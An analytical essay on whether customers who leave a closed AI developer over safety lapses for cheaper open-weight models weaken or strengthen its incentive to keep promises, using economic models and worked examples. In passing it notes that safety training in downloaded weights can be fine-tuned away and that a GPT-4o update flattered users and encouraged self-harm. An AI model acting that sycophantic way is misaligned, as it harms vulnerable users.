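# Open-weight models as the alternative when customers leave a closed AI developer over safety

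## Open-weight models and the customer's threat to leave

A company that wants to build on a large language model can buy access to one that stays on the developer's machines, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading systems. It can instead use a model that the developer has published for anyone to download, such as GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama.

Suppose a firm runs its customer support on purchased access to a closed model, then learns that the developer released a new model without the dangerous-capability tests it had promised to run before every release. The firm wants to leave, and the cheapest adequate replacement is a downloadable model. But downloadable models usually have weaker safeguards, and anyone with a copy can remove them. A firm that leaves over safety may therefore end up with a less safe model. The developer can work this out too, so it doesn't expect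 the firm to leave and has little to fear from the threat.

### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its data and code are public. People often call such models "open source", but most are less open than that term implies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large survey of the research, gives the example of Llama, whose weights Meta publishes without the training code and under a licence that restricts what users may do.

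A closed model is one that customers can use only through the products or interfaces of its developer or licensed partners. Businesses usually use an API, which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on their own examples, but the developer still keeps the weights.

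In early 2026, the same survey put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. An open-weight model is therefore a plausible replacement for a closed one in a lot of work, roughly whatever the best closed model could do a year earlier.

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't take them back once people have downloaded them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. It couldn't do the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it. When the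 paper appeared, users were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from the repository Hugging Face.

### Three ways to use open weights

Safeguards come in two kinds. Model-level safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, are trained into the weights. Whoever serves the model runs system-level safeguards around it, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring for abuse, identity checks, and account bans. Developers of closed models use both. When a developer publishes weights, the download includes the model-level safeguards, but the system-level ones exist only if whoever serves the model chooses to run them.

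**The developer's own service.** Many developers of open-weight models also sell access to them. The customer sends its requests to the developer's machines, as it would with a closed model, and the developer can run every kind of system-level safeguard, though its safeguards may not be good. The developer may also start selling access and release the weights at different times. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and GLM's developer Z.AI, describes how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI opened API access, and it released the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Until the weights were released, paying customers could use GLM-5.3 only as they would a closed model.

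**An independent host** is a cloud company that downloads the weights and sells access to them. The model's refusals carry over unless the host has altered it, but classifiers and monitoring are up to the host. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that if hosts carelessly let business customers attach standing instructions to every end user's prompt, those customers may gain a way around the model's guardrails. OpenAI also found the gpt-oss models weaker than its closed o4-mini at stopping end users from overriding the operator's instructions, so a firm that relies on such instructions to block jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safeguards) may get less protection from them. If the developer publishes a repaired version, the host decides whether to install it.

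A customer that self-hosts runs the downloaded weights on hardware it owns or rents, where the developer can't see how the model is used. The developer can ship filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that a user who has the model can trivially switch them off. Tse and colleagues describe safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Harmless examples can weaken it too, so a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own support tickets might weaken the model's refusals without intending to or noticing.

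| How the customer gets the model | Who can run system-level safeguards | State of the model-level safeguards | Who can repair or withdraw the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model | The developer or its licensed partner | As the developer trained them | The developer, for every customer |
| Open weights, developer's own service | The developer | As the developer trained them | The developer, on its own service only |
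| Open weights, independent host | The host | As trained, unless the host alters the model | The host, on its own machines |
| Open weights, self-hosting | The customer | As trained, unless the customer alters the model | The customer, for its own copy |

Although anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, a particular customer may well keep them. The support firm has no reason to strip out refusals. It can run its own filter, and with enough effort its self-hosted system might protect its users about as well as the old one did. The developer does lose its ability to catch a malicious customer, but the support firm never was one. The harm from removable safeguards falls mostly on third parties, though the firm has to do the work of rebuilding the filters.

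The firm has to know which copy it is running, because other people compress, merge and retrain open weights and upload the results. The developer's safety evaluation of the original does not carry over to these versions, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes in comparing open release with controlled access.

### The product and the company behind it

"Safety" covers two things a customer might care about. Product safety is how well a model resists misuse and protects the customer who deploys it. Developer conduct is how carefully a company trains, tests, contains and releases its models. In the example at the start, the developer failed on conduct, but the model the support firm was paying for may have been as well guarded after the news as before.

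*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) recounts that OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and published the weights. Other people have since released hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. The testing reflects well on OpenAI's conduct, but it did not prevent others from removing the product's safeguards. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have done the work privately, but customers cannot tell.

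A customer can leave over product safety or over the developer's conduct, and the alternative may be worse on one but not the other. If the support firm worries that its chatbot will give a teenager instructions for self-harm, switching to a model with weaker refusals increases that risk unless the firm adds its own safeguards. But if the firm objects to its supplier building systems that the supplier cannot contain, it might reasonably accept weaker refusals from a company that it thinks takes fewer risks.

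### Exit, and what a broken promise costs

The standard terms for how unhappy customers respond come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm's quality slips, its customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty is whatever keeps them from leaving at once, which gives their complaints time to work. Exit here means withdrawing some or all business from a supplier, so a firm that moves a third of its requests to another model has partly exited.

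Exit disciplines a company through its revenue. Customers don't have to explain why they leave, because falling sales give managers a reason to find out. On the developer's books, though, a customer who cancelled over a skipped safety test looks just like one who found a lower price. Customers who use voice can explain their reasons, but a supplier can ignore them if they have nowhere to go. Hirschman also worried that the customers who care most about quality might leave first, since their complaints might have done the most good.

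*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) later turned the idea into a formal model and tested it on tweets that customers sent to major US airlines. In the model, customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, where a few sellers dominate. If the same holds for AI, a growing supply of open-weight models would lead to fewer complaints and more customers leaving quietly.

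How seriously a supplier takes either response depends on the customer's outside option, meaning its best alternative if it leaves. For the support firm, this could be an open-weight model or a closed model from another developer. The option's value depends on the new model's price and ability, and on the work of rewriting and retesting the firm's software. For a customer leaving over safety, it also depends on how safe the new model is.

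Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much a seller must stand to lose before it keeps its promises. They assumed that no court enforces the promises, that managers don't value honesty for its own sake, and that buyers can't judge quality before they buy. A seller can therefore supply the low-quality version at the high-quality price and keep what it saves, but only for one period, because every buyer then finds out and stops buying.

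Let *h* be what an honest seller earns each year above the costs that it could recover by quitting the business, *c* what it would earn in the one year in which it cheats, and *r* the interest rate. The honest stream is worth *h/r* today and the year of cheating is worth *c*/(1 + *r*). The seller keeps its promise only if the honest stream is worth more, that is, if

*c* < *h* × (1 + *r*)/*r*.

At an interest rate of 5% the multiplier is 21. A developer that earns $10 million a year by keeping its word would break it only if a year of cheating brought in more than $210 million.

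In this model, if competition pushes the price down to cost, *h* is zero, so the seller loses nothing when customers leave and always cheats. The profit margin keeps quality up, so customers who want promises kept have to pay more than the product's cost.

The result rests on the generous assumptions that all buyers learn of the cheating by the next period and that all of them then stop buying, which they can do because many other sellers have identical technology. If the alternatives are poor enough that only a share *s* of the business leaves, while the rest stays on the old terms, the same arithmetic gives a limit of *h* × (1 + *s/r*). If a tenth of the customers leave, the developer in the example will break its promise for anything over $30 million. Most of the disagreement about open-weight models and exit can be read as a disagreement about *s*, and about what happens to *h* when a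 cheap substitute is always available.

AI also differs from Klein and Leffler's model, in which buyers discover poor quality by using the product. A customer can use a language model for years without learning that its developer skipped a test, and the people endangered by the skipped test may not be customers. So the penalty depends heavily on news. The business that a developer loses because others learn that it broke a promise is the part of the penalty called the reputational sanction.

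### Why it matters when promises are voluntary

Developers make many safety promises that no regulator can fine them for breaking, which makes the choices of a support firm matter much more. These promises usually appear in a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out the precautions it will take when its models reach certain levels of danger. The number of companies publishing these frameworks more than doubled during 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). In the European Union, however, the AI Act imposes requirements on developers of general-purpose models, with a voluntary code of practice to help them comply.

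Elsewhere, a safety framework mostly binds a company only for as long as the company wants it to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, which released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one. The paper adds that outsiders can't verify whether a company has followed its framework or whether the framework works.

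The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names reputational, legal and commercial constraints as the reasons frontier developers currently have to deploy their models safely. Where the law doesn't apply, only the reputational and commercial constraints remain, and both work partly through customers' willingness to leave. People disagree about what customers achieve by leaving for an open-weight model.

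One view is that leaving over safety is self-defeating, because the customer ends up with a less safe model and developers, knowing this, stop taking the threat seriously. Another is that leaving still punishes the developer, which loses the revenue wherever the customer goes. A third is that open-weight competition mainly hurts cautious developers, because most customers who switch want lower prices or fewer restrictions, and they leave the developers that spend the most on safeguards.

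## The case that leaving over safety defeats itself

The argument that leaving over safety defeats itself rests on five premises, and different people hold different ones:

- Only the loss of customers holds the developer to its promise. Klein and Leffler assumed this about sellers in general, and it roughly fits AI developers wherever the law doesn't make them follow their own safety frameworks.
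- The customer's best alternative is an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lends this some support by putting the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the closed ones, though a good alternative isn't necessarily the best one.
- The open-weight model is less safe than the closed model is after the breach. Casper and colleagues, and Tse and colleagues, describe how easily people can undo the safeguards in downloaded weights. That makes open weights less safe than a well-guarded closed model, which is a weaker claim.
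- Customers who object to the breach value safety too highly for a lower price to win them over. Hirschman's work on which customers leave first bears on this.
- The developer understands all of this and keeps a promise only when breaking it would cost more. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, assume that firms reason this way about bonuses that no court can make them pay.

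None of these works states the whole argument, and the older ones aren't about AI at all.

### Two meanings of "self-defeating"

The claim that leaving over safety defeats itself can mean two things. The first is that the threat to leave isn't credible, because the customer would be less safe after leaving. The customer therefore stays, and the developer ignores the threat. The second is that customers do leave, end up on a less safe model, and make AI use as a whole less safe than if they had stayed.

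A market can include both customers who never leave over safety and customers who do damage by leaving, because some customers care about safety much more than others.

### Who leaves after a breach

Put safety on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *sC* be the level the developer promised, *sC′* the level after the breach, and *sO* the level of the open-weight model. Let *t* be what a customer would pay to go from 0 to 1 on that scale. Finally, let *D* be the open model's advantage apart from safety, which is the money it saves minus the usefulness it lacks and the cost of switching. The customer leaves when

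*t* × (*sC′* − *sO*) < *D*.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The developer promised 0.9 and now delivers 0.7, while the open model is at 0.4. A customer that moves to the open model saves 60, but loses 20 in usefulness and spends 10 on rewriting and retesting software, so *D* is 30. Customers are all the same size, and their values of *t* are spread evenly from 0 to 200.

Before the breach, the safety gap is 0.5, so customers with *t* below 60, who make up 30% of the market, already use the open model. The breach narrows the gap to 0.3, which raises the cutoff to 100. Customers between 60 and 100, another 20% of the market, now leave, and the most safety-minded half stays.

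The customers that lose the most from the breach are the least likely to leave. A customer with *t* = 80 loses 16 from the breach. It would lose another 24 in safety by moving to the open model but gain 30 in other ways, so it leaves. A customer with *t* = 150 loses 30 from the breach, but it stays because moving would lose it a further 45 in safety for the same gain of 30.

So the safety-minded half can't credibly threaten to leave, but customers who care less about safety can. If only those customers leave, the developer loses two sevenths (29%) of its business. Under the rule derived earlier from Klein and Leffler's model, at 5% interest, a developer that earns $10 million a year by keeping its word would then break it for any gain above about $67 million. If every customer left, the gain would have to exceed $210 million.

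The departures also reduce average safety across all customers. The average is 0.75 before the breach. The breach alone would lower it to 0.61, and with the departures it falls to 0.55.

But customers only do this damage when the threat of leaving has already failed to prevent a breach, so the threat can still be worth having. If nobody would leave after a breach, the developer breaks its promise for any gain above $10 million, and average safety falls to 0.61. If 29% would leave, the developer breaks its promise only for gains above $67 million. Average safety then stays at 0.75 when it keeps the promise and falls to 0.55 when it doesn't. On these numbers, customers' willingness to leave raises expected safety if it prevents more than 30% of the breaches that would otherwise happen.

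The developer can also keep those customers without improving safety, which is a harder problem for the threat. If it cuts its price by 12, *D* drops to 18, the cutoff goes back to 60, and nobody leaves, but safety stays at 0.7.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this sort of bargaining. One provider of a language model chooses how much to invest in safety, then negotiates an access fee with each of several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers unqualified legal advice about cancellations. The provider bears none of that cost directly and profits from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model. Tsoy finds that the provider may underinvest because the fees don't fully compensate it for the value its safety work creates. In Tsoy's analysis, a firm that can't agree on a fee goes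 without the language model. If the firm could use an open-weight model, it would have a better fallback and could presumably negotiate a lower fee.

Customers with an alternative might get a discount instead of a safer product, which would fit the view that leaving over safety defeats itself. But this extrapolates from a model with a single provider, and Tsoy focuses on lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. In the model, the provider also commits to its safety investment before the firms negotiate, so it cannot promise one level and deliver another.

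### When the open model has nothing else to offer

People who argue that leaving over safety defeats itself often stress how cheap open-weight models are. In the worked example, the low price weakens their argument, because customers leave only to save 60.

Suppose switching costs 50 instead of 10, which makes *D* −10. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes one way such costs can build up. It models a company that adapts a developer's foundation model for its own users and gets better at this as people use the application. What the company learns is specific to that developer's foundation model, so the longer it stays, the more it gives up by moving to a new entrant. A firm that has spent two years tuning its prompts and tests to one supplier's model is in this position.

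With *D* at −10, nobody uses the open model before or after the breach. The developer can cut safety from 0.9 to 0.7, or to 0.5, without losing any customers. The first customers to leave, those with *t* near 200, would go when safety fell to about 0.35. Safety has to fall that far below the open model's 0.4 before the gain in safety outweighs the 10 they lose by switching. If safety fell to 0.2, three quarters of customers would leave.

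Customers therefore can't use the threat to leave to hold the developer to a promised safety level of 0.9, but they can use it to keep safety from falling below roughly the open model's level. This is the strict version of the claim that the threat isn't credible, and it requires an open model that is less safe and not worth switching to for other reasons.

### Adding a safer closed rival

The analysis so far assumes that customers can choose only between the developer and the open model. The next case returns *D* to 30 and adds a rival developer of closed models, with the same price and usefulness as the original developer, a safety level of 0.85, and a switching cost of 10.

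Before the breach, nobody uses the rival because it is slightly less safe than the developer and moving to it carries a switching cost. After the breach, the rival is 0.15 safer than the developer, which makes it worth switching to for anyone with *t* above about 67. The open model is still worth switching to for anyone with *t* below 100, so the developer loses all its remaining customers, who make up 70% of the market. Those with *t* above about 89 go to the rival, and the rest go to the open model.

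| Alternatives | Share of the developer's customers who leave | Average safety, before and after the breach | Yearly gain that would tempt a developer earning $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open model only, *D* = −10 | None | 0.90, then 0.70 | Above $10 million |
| Open model only, *D* = 30 | 29% | 0.75, then 0.55 | Above $67 million |
| Open model with *D* = 30, plus closed rival | All | 0.75, then 0.65 | Above $210 million |

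With the rival in the market, leaving also no longer reduces safety on average. Safety is 0.65 after customers leave, even though some of them choose the open model, compared with 0.61 if everyone had stayed after the breach.

Leaving over safety defeats itself only if the open-weight alternative is less safe and there is no safer rival that customers can afford to switch to. Where departing customers actually go is a separate empirical question, so the answer can't be assumed.

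The result is also very sensitive to the rival's safety level. At 0.75, the rival would attract nobody, because even the most safety-minded customer would gain only enough to offset the switching cost. At 0.8, it would attract essentially the whole safety-minded half. A developer that cuts corners on safety alone can therefore lose those customers to a safer rival. If the entire closed industry falls to 0.7 together, the rival no longer offers a safety advantage, and the argument that leaving defeats itself applies again.

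### Who leaves first, and who is left to complain

Hirschman worried that the customers who care most about quality leave first. This applies when the substitute is better and more expensive, as in his best-known example of parents who take their children out of a declining public school and pay for a private one. If the substitute is worse and cheaper, these customers leave last, so the firm keeps its most demanding critics.

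A less safe open-weight model is the worse and cheaper kind of substitute. In the example, it draws away customers with *t* between 60 and 100, while those above 100 stay with the closed developer. A safer closed rival instead takes the most safety-minded customers.

*Switching Beers?* found the same asymmetry in a consumer market. It estimated demand for competing brands and found that buyers of the low-quality beer switched to the high-quality one more readily than the reverse, which left the high-quality brewer better protected from price competition. The study shows that a cheap, inferior product can be a weak threat to a good one, though its evidence comes from beer drinkers, not businesses choosing a language model.

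Safety-minded customers who stay can still complain, and complaint can work when customers feel that a firm has broken its word. In Levy and Young's (2020) reading, Coca-Cola had an unwritten promise to its customers that the drink wouldn't change. In 1930 the company accepted a permanently higher cost of making each drink rather than a one-time expense that would have altered the quality. In 1985 it replaced the drink with New Coke, which caused a public outcry that Levy and Young explain using Hirschman's framework. The company brought the old drink back within three months.

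Hirschman conjectured that customers complain more when they have fewer places to go. Gans and colleagues expect the same because they treat complaint as part of an unwritten bargain between a firm and its customers, and such bargains are easier to sustain in concentrated markets. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, are more cautious about the theory because competition can raise or lower the number of complaints, depending on the assumptions. Their data on local telephone service nevertheless gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture.

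This is probably only a little comfort to a customer with no good alternative. Coca-Cola's customers could taste the difference, and the company could see that they might buy something else. A developer has less reason to listen to its safety-minded customers if it knows they would be worse off anywhere else. Their complaints would have to work in some other way, such as by embarrassing the developer in front of its staff or bringing in a regulator.

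### What outside options do to unwritten promises

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy studied a different kind of unwritten promise, but the structure is close. A firm tells a worker that it will pay a bonus for good work. Both can see whether the work was good, but neither could prove it in court, so the firm can refuse to pay. If it does, the worker never trusts it again. In the 1993 working-paper version, Baker and colleagues show that the firm pays a bonus *b* only if

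*V*/*r* ≥ *b*,

where *V* is its expected yearly profit from a relationship in which it keeps its word and *r* is the interest rate.

The promise can fail suddenly as the firm gets less patient. In one numerical example, a firm with a rate of 5% can credibly promise the ideal bonus. At 7% it can promise 89% of that bonus, and at 10% it can't credibly promise any.

The discount rate can also include the chance that the relationship ends for outside reasons, which matters in an industry that changes as fast as AI. A developer that discounts the future at 5% and sees a 10% chance each year that its market disappears should act as if its rate were 16.7%. In the earlier example, the smallest gain that would tempt the developer to commit a breach then drops from $210 million to $70 million, even if every customer would leave afterward.

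Outside options enter in two places. One is what the firm can do after breaking its word. Suppose the worker will no longer believe in bonuses but will still work for pay tied to something a court can check, such as the number of items produced. If that arrangement earns the firm *F* a year, the condition becomes

(*V* − *F*)/*r* ≥ *b*.

As *F* approaches *V*, the firm has less to lose by breaking an unwritten promise. Baker and colleagues conclude that once these enforceable contracts work well enough, no unwritten promise is credible, including promises that would otherwise have produced the best possible outcome.

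For an AI developer, *F* is what it can earn from customers who no longer believe its safety promises but keep buying on terms a court can enforce, such as price, speed and uptime. In the worked example, the safety-minded half of the market gives the developer this kind of fallback. This is probably the strongest theoretical support for the claim that the threat isn't credible, and it doesn't require the developer to be unusually cynical.

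In the model, having a better alternative job doesn't help the worker hold the firm to its promise of a bonus. If a cheating firm would have to shut down, a higher alternative wage weakens the promise. The firm must pay more to keep the worker, so the relationship is worth less to it and the largest bonus it can credibly promise shrinks. If the firm has a profitable fallback, the alternative wage makes no difference, because the firm must match it whether or not it cheats.

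A cheap open-weight model could do the same to an AI developer by lowering what the developer can charge for honest work. But the worker in the economic model always punishes a broken promise, no matter how good the other job is, while a developer's customer may have to tolerate one because it has nowhere better to go. A better alternative makes that customer more likely to punish the developer, but it also makes the relationship less profitable.

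Which effect is larger depends on the numbers. Take the developer that earns $10 million a year and would lose no customers after breaking its safety promise. If a cheap open model halves its honest earnings to $5 million but leads 29% of customers to leave after a breach, the gain needed to tempt it to break the promise rises from $10 million to about $34 million. In this case the cheap model strengthens the promise, even though it reduces the profit that was supposed to support it.

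### What customers can actually see

The formula treats safety as one number that every customer can read, and neither part of that is true.

The skipped test in the support firm's case was a failure of conduct. A firm that cares only about product safety might see no drop from *sC* to *sC′*, and would then have no reason to leave over safety. A firm that cares about conduct would see a drop, but it would then have to compare how the two developers behave, and an open-weight model's weaker refusals are little evidence of that. The argument that leaving defeats itself is most convincing when the breach and the comparison both concern product safety.

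Even for product safety, *sO* depends on who is using the model. Suppose the support firm can run its own filter, which costs 10 and raises *sO* from 0.4 to 0.6. The gap after the breach shrinks to 0.1 and *D* to 20, so the firm would leave at any value of *t* below 200. If every customer could do this at the same cost, they would all leave. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far real open-weight models fall short and how much of the gap a customer can close.

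Customers also have trouble telling whether a developer is safe. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated interactions between users and developers in which checking on a developer costs something. Developers are either safe, which costs them extra, or unsafe, which may bring a penalty. Some users check every time and stop using the system if they find it unsafe, while others trust the developer and rarely or never check.

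Suppose a developer earns 10 each time someone uses its system, safety costs it 2, there is no penalty, and the parties meet ten times. If users always check, an unsafe developer makes one sale and averages 1 per round, while a safe one averages 8. If users never check, the unsafe developer averages 10 and the safe one 8. Once developers are behaving well, checking looks like a waste of money, and users who stop come out ahead until enough of them have stopped to make unsafe development more profitable.

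Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes: AI is unsafe and people avoid it, AI is unsafe but widely used, or AI is safe and widely used. The third occurs when the penalty for being unsafe is larger than the cost of safety and it is still practical for users to check at least occasionally.

A customer who doesn't know about a breach won't leave, however good the alternative is, and this weakens the threat of exit with or without open-weight models. Bashir and colleagues' model can't show whether open-weight alternatives make this problem better or worse, because a user's only other option in it is to go without AI. They leave competition between developers to later work.

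When customers judge safety badly, leaving can be self-defeating in one sense but not the other. Whether the threat to leave is credible depends on how safe customers believe the open model is, but the damage depends on how safe it actually is. Suppose that after the breach customers wrongly think the open model is as safe as the closed one. With *D* at 30 they would all leave, so the developer would need a gain of more than $210 million to risk breaking its promise. But if it did break its promise, the whole market would end up at 0.4. Customers who instead think open-weight models are more dangerous than they are would stay with a developer they could safely have left.

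## The case that leaving still punishes the developer

A customer who moves to a less safe model still stops paying the closed developer. If the support firm was spending $100,000 a year on the closed model, the developer loses $100,000 a year, whether the firm is happy with GLM, unhappy with it, or answering tickets by hand. That loss is the deterrent, and people who call leaving self-defeating miss it because they look at what the customer gets.

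That loss can hurt a closed developer more than its share of sales suggests. When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it warned that customers mostly pay by use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth than expected could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI by 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

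On those figures the quarter's operating profit was about $1.8 billion. If revenue fell by a tenth and costs stayed the same, profit would fall by about nine tenths. That is an upper bound, because some costs would fall and a developer short of computing capacity could sell what departing customers stop using to someone else. Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand, so a boycott wouldn't bankrupt it soon.

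Shareholders might react sooner. Anthropic was worth nearly $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November, according to a headline carried with 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors kept to that ratio, each dollar of yearly revenue lost for good would lower the company's value by about $22.

Anthropic also warned investors that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and business, so its managers have at least considered that risk. But companies list nearly every risk in such filings, which Mowshowitz describes as mostly repetitious boilerplate.

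### How much deterrence makes up for the damage

In the worked example, customers' willingness to leave is worth having if it prevents more than 30% of breaches. A breach lowers average safety by 0.14 (0.2 for 70% of the market), and the departures lower it by another 0.06 (0.3 for 20% of the market), which is 30% of the total loss.

In general, if a breach costs *B* and the departures add *L*, leaving has to prevent more than this share of breaches:

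*L*/(*B* + *L*).

Whether customers' willingness to leave prevents that many breaches depends on how much the developer could gain from them. Suppose the gain from breaking its promise is equally likely to be any amount up to $100 million. If 29% of customers would leave, the smallest gain for which the developer would break its promise rises from $10 million to $67 million, which prevents 63% of breaches. If the gain could instead be any amount up to $250 million, the same 29% would prevent only 24% of breaches, so their willingness to leave would make AI use less safe on average.

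When more customers would leave, each breach does more damage but there are fewer breaches.

| Share of the developer's customers who would leave | Gain that would tempt the developer | Average safety after a breach | Share of breaches that leaving must prevent | Share it prevents, gains up to $100 million | Share it prevents, gains up to $250 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29% | Above $67 million | 0.55 | 30% | 63% | 24% |
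| 64% | Above $139 million | 0.475 | 49% | 100% | 54% |
| All | Above $210 million | 0.40 | 60% | 100% | 83% |

A weak threat to leave can therefore lower expected safety, even where a strong threat would raise it. With gains up to $250 million, expected safety is 0.62 if no customers would leave, 0.60 if 29% would, and 0.69 if all would. It rises above 0.62 when a little over half of the developer's customers would carry out the threat.

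All of this assumes that customers who leave can only switch to an open model with a safety level of 0.4. If they can switch to the safer closed rival from the earlier example, their departures raise average safety after a breach, so leaving is worthwhile even if it doesn't deter breaches.

### Making the threat believable

Customers have to make the threat before the breach and carry it out afterwards, when the damage is done and many of them would be better off staying. Leaving makes the customer with *t* = 150 worse off by 15.

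A public pledge to leave helps because a customer that makes one and then stays looks dishonest. The support firm, for example, could tell its own customers that it will stop buying from any AI supplier that skips a promised safety test. If each customer loses 15 by going back on a pledge, everyone with *t* below 150 leaves, which gives the 64% in the table. A loss of 30 would be enough to make everyone leave. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's terms, pledges shrink the business a developer can fall back on after breaking an unwritten promise, so it loses more by breaking one.

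Pledges also make it harder for the developer to keep customers by cutting prices. In the earlier example, a price cut of 12 kept all of them. If breaking a pledge costs 15, then 36% of customers leave despite the same cut.

A price cut punishes the developer if it makes the cut only because of the breach. A developer that earned 24 on each customer and cuts its price by 12 loses half its profit, as much as if it had lost half its customers. Closed developers do cut prices in response to cheap open models. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks' $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have done so to reduce the Chinese models' cost advantage. They were responding to price competition, though, so this is evidence that customers have leverage, not that anyone has used it for safety.

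It's harder to see why any one firm would make the pledge. Every customer benefits if the developer keeps its promises, but only those who leave bear the burden of carrying out the threat. Organizers of a boycott, such as the one against ChatGPT in 2026, try to solve this by getting many customers to leave together.

A firm loses less by moving only some of its work because it doesn't value safety equally in every task. The support firm may care a great deal about what its chatbot tells a teenager and very little about the safeguards on the model that sorts tickets into folders. In the example, a task with *t* between 60 and 100 is worth moving after the breach, even if *t* is far above 100 for the firm's other tasks. (Tasks below 60 would already be on the open model.) The firm can therefore credibly threaten to move some of its work, even though a threat to move everything would be a bluff.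 Since customers mostly pay by use, the developer loses that revenue as soon as the work moves.

A firm that already uses several suppliers can more easily leave any one of them. PPC Land (2026) gives two examples from advertising software. Newton Research's analytics application has access to Claude, Llama and a Mistral model, and Kochava's StationOne connects several families of models.

If every customer had already paid the switching cost of 10, *D* would be 40 instead of 30. After a breach, 44% of the developer's customers would leave instead of 29%, and the gain needed to tempt the developer into a breach would rise from $67 million to about $85 million. But the share of the market using the open model while the developer keeps its word would also grow, from 30% to 40%, and average safety before any breach would fall from 0.75 to 0.70.

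### The open letter on competition and control

Many companies want this freedom to switch for reasons unrelated to safety. On 24 July 2026, a group of them published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter in full. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the campaign to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

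The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition because many organisations can build on, adapt and serve the same model. They expect more competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as among model developers, which would lower prices. They also argue that open weights give customers more control, because a company can keep its data to itself, adapt the model to its needs and run it wherever it likes, without being locked into a single provider or losing what it has built.

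The letter contains nothing about leaving a supplier over safety, but a company that isn't locked in can leave for any reason, including a broken safety promise. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. They add that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because they can be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

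Reports differ on how many organisations signed because the list kept growing. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) preserves the first version, which has 25 names. PPC Land counted 77 around 27 July and dated all the signatures to 24 July, but its list includes Google and OpenAI, which joined over the following weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft put the total at more than 270 on 3 August.

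Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open weights. Shepard (2026) points out that it could raise sales of chips from firms like Nvidia, and several other signatories, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, sell access to open-weight models. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that open weights make AI safer. Dario Amodei's view is better evidence on competition and control. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models and didn't sign, yet he agreed in a post on the company's website that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers greater control.

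### Whether the move endangers anyone else

The deterrence calculation counts every move to the open model as a loss of 0.3 in safety, but the loss may be much smaller for people outside the firm. An open model endangers them largely because a criminal can strip out its refusals and run it unobserved. The weights are public, so a criminal can do that whether or not the support firm uses the model.

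In the same post, dated 27 July 2026, Amodei made a similar argument about bans. US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei accepted that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. But he argued that banning US businesses from using them would not reduce this risk, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He preferred mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

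Amodei's premise applies to customers who leave a developer over safety, though he didn't discuss them. If stopping a lawful firm from using an open model doesn't reduce the risk of misuse, a lawful firm that starts using one shouldn't increase it. His argument also ran against Anthropic's commercial interest, because a ban would have protected it from competition, as he acknowledged. But he was answering an accusation and had a reason to distance the company from bans.

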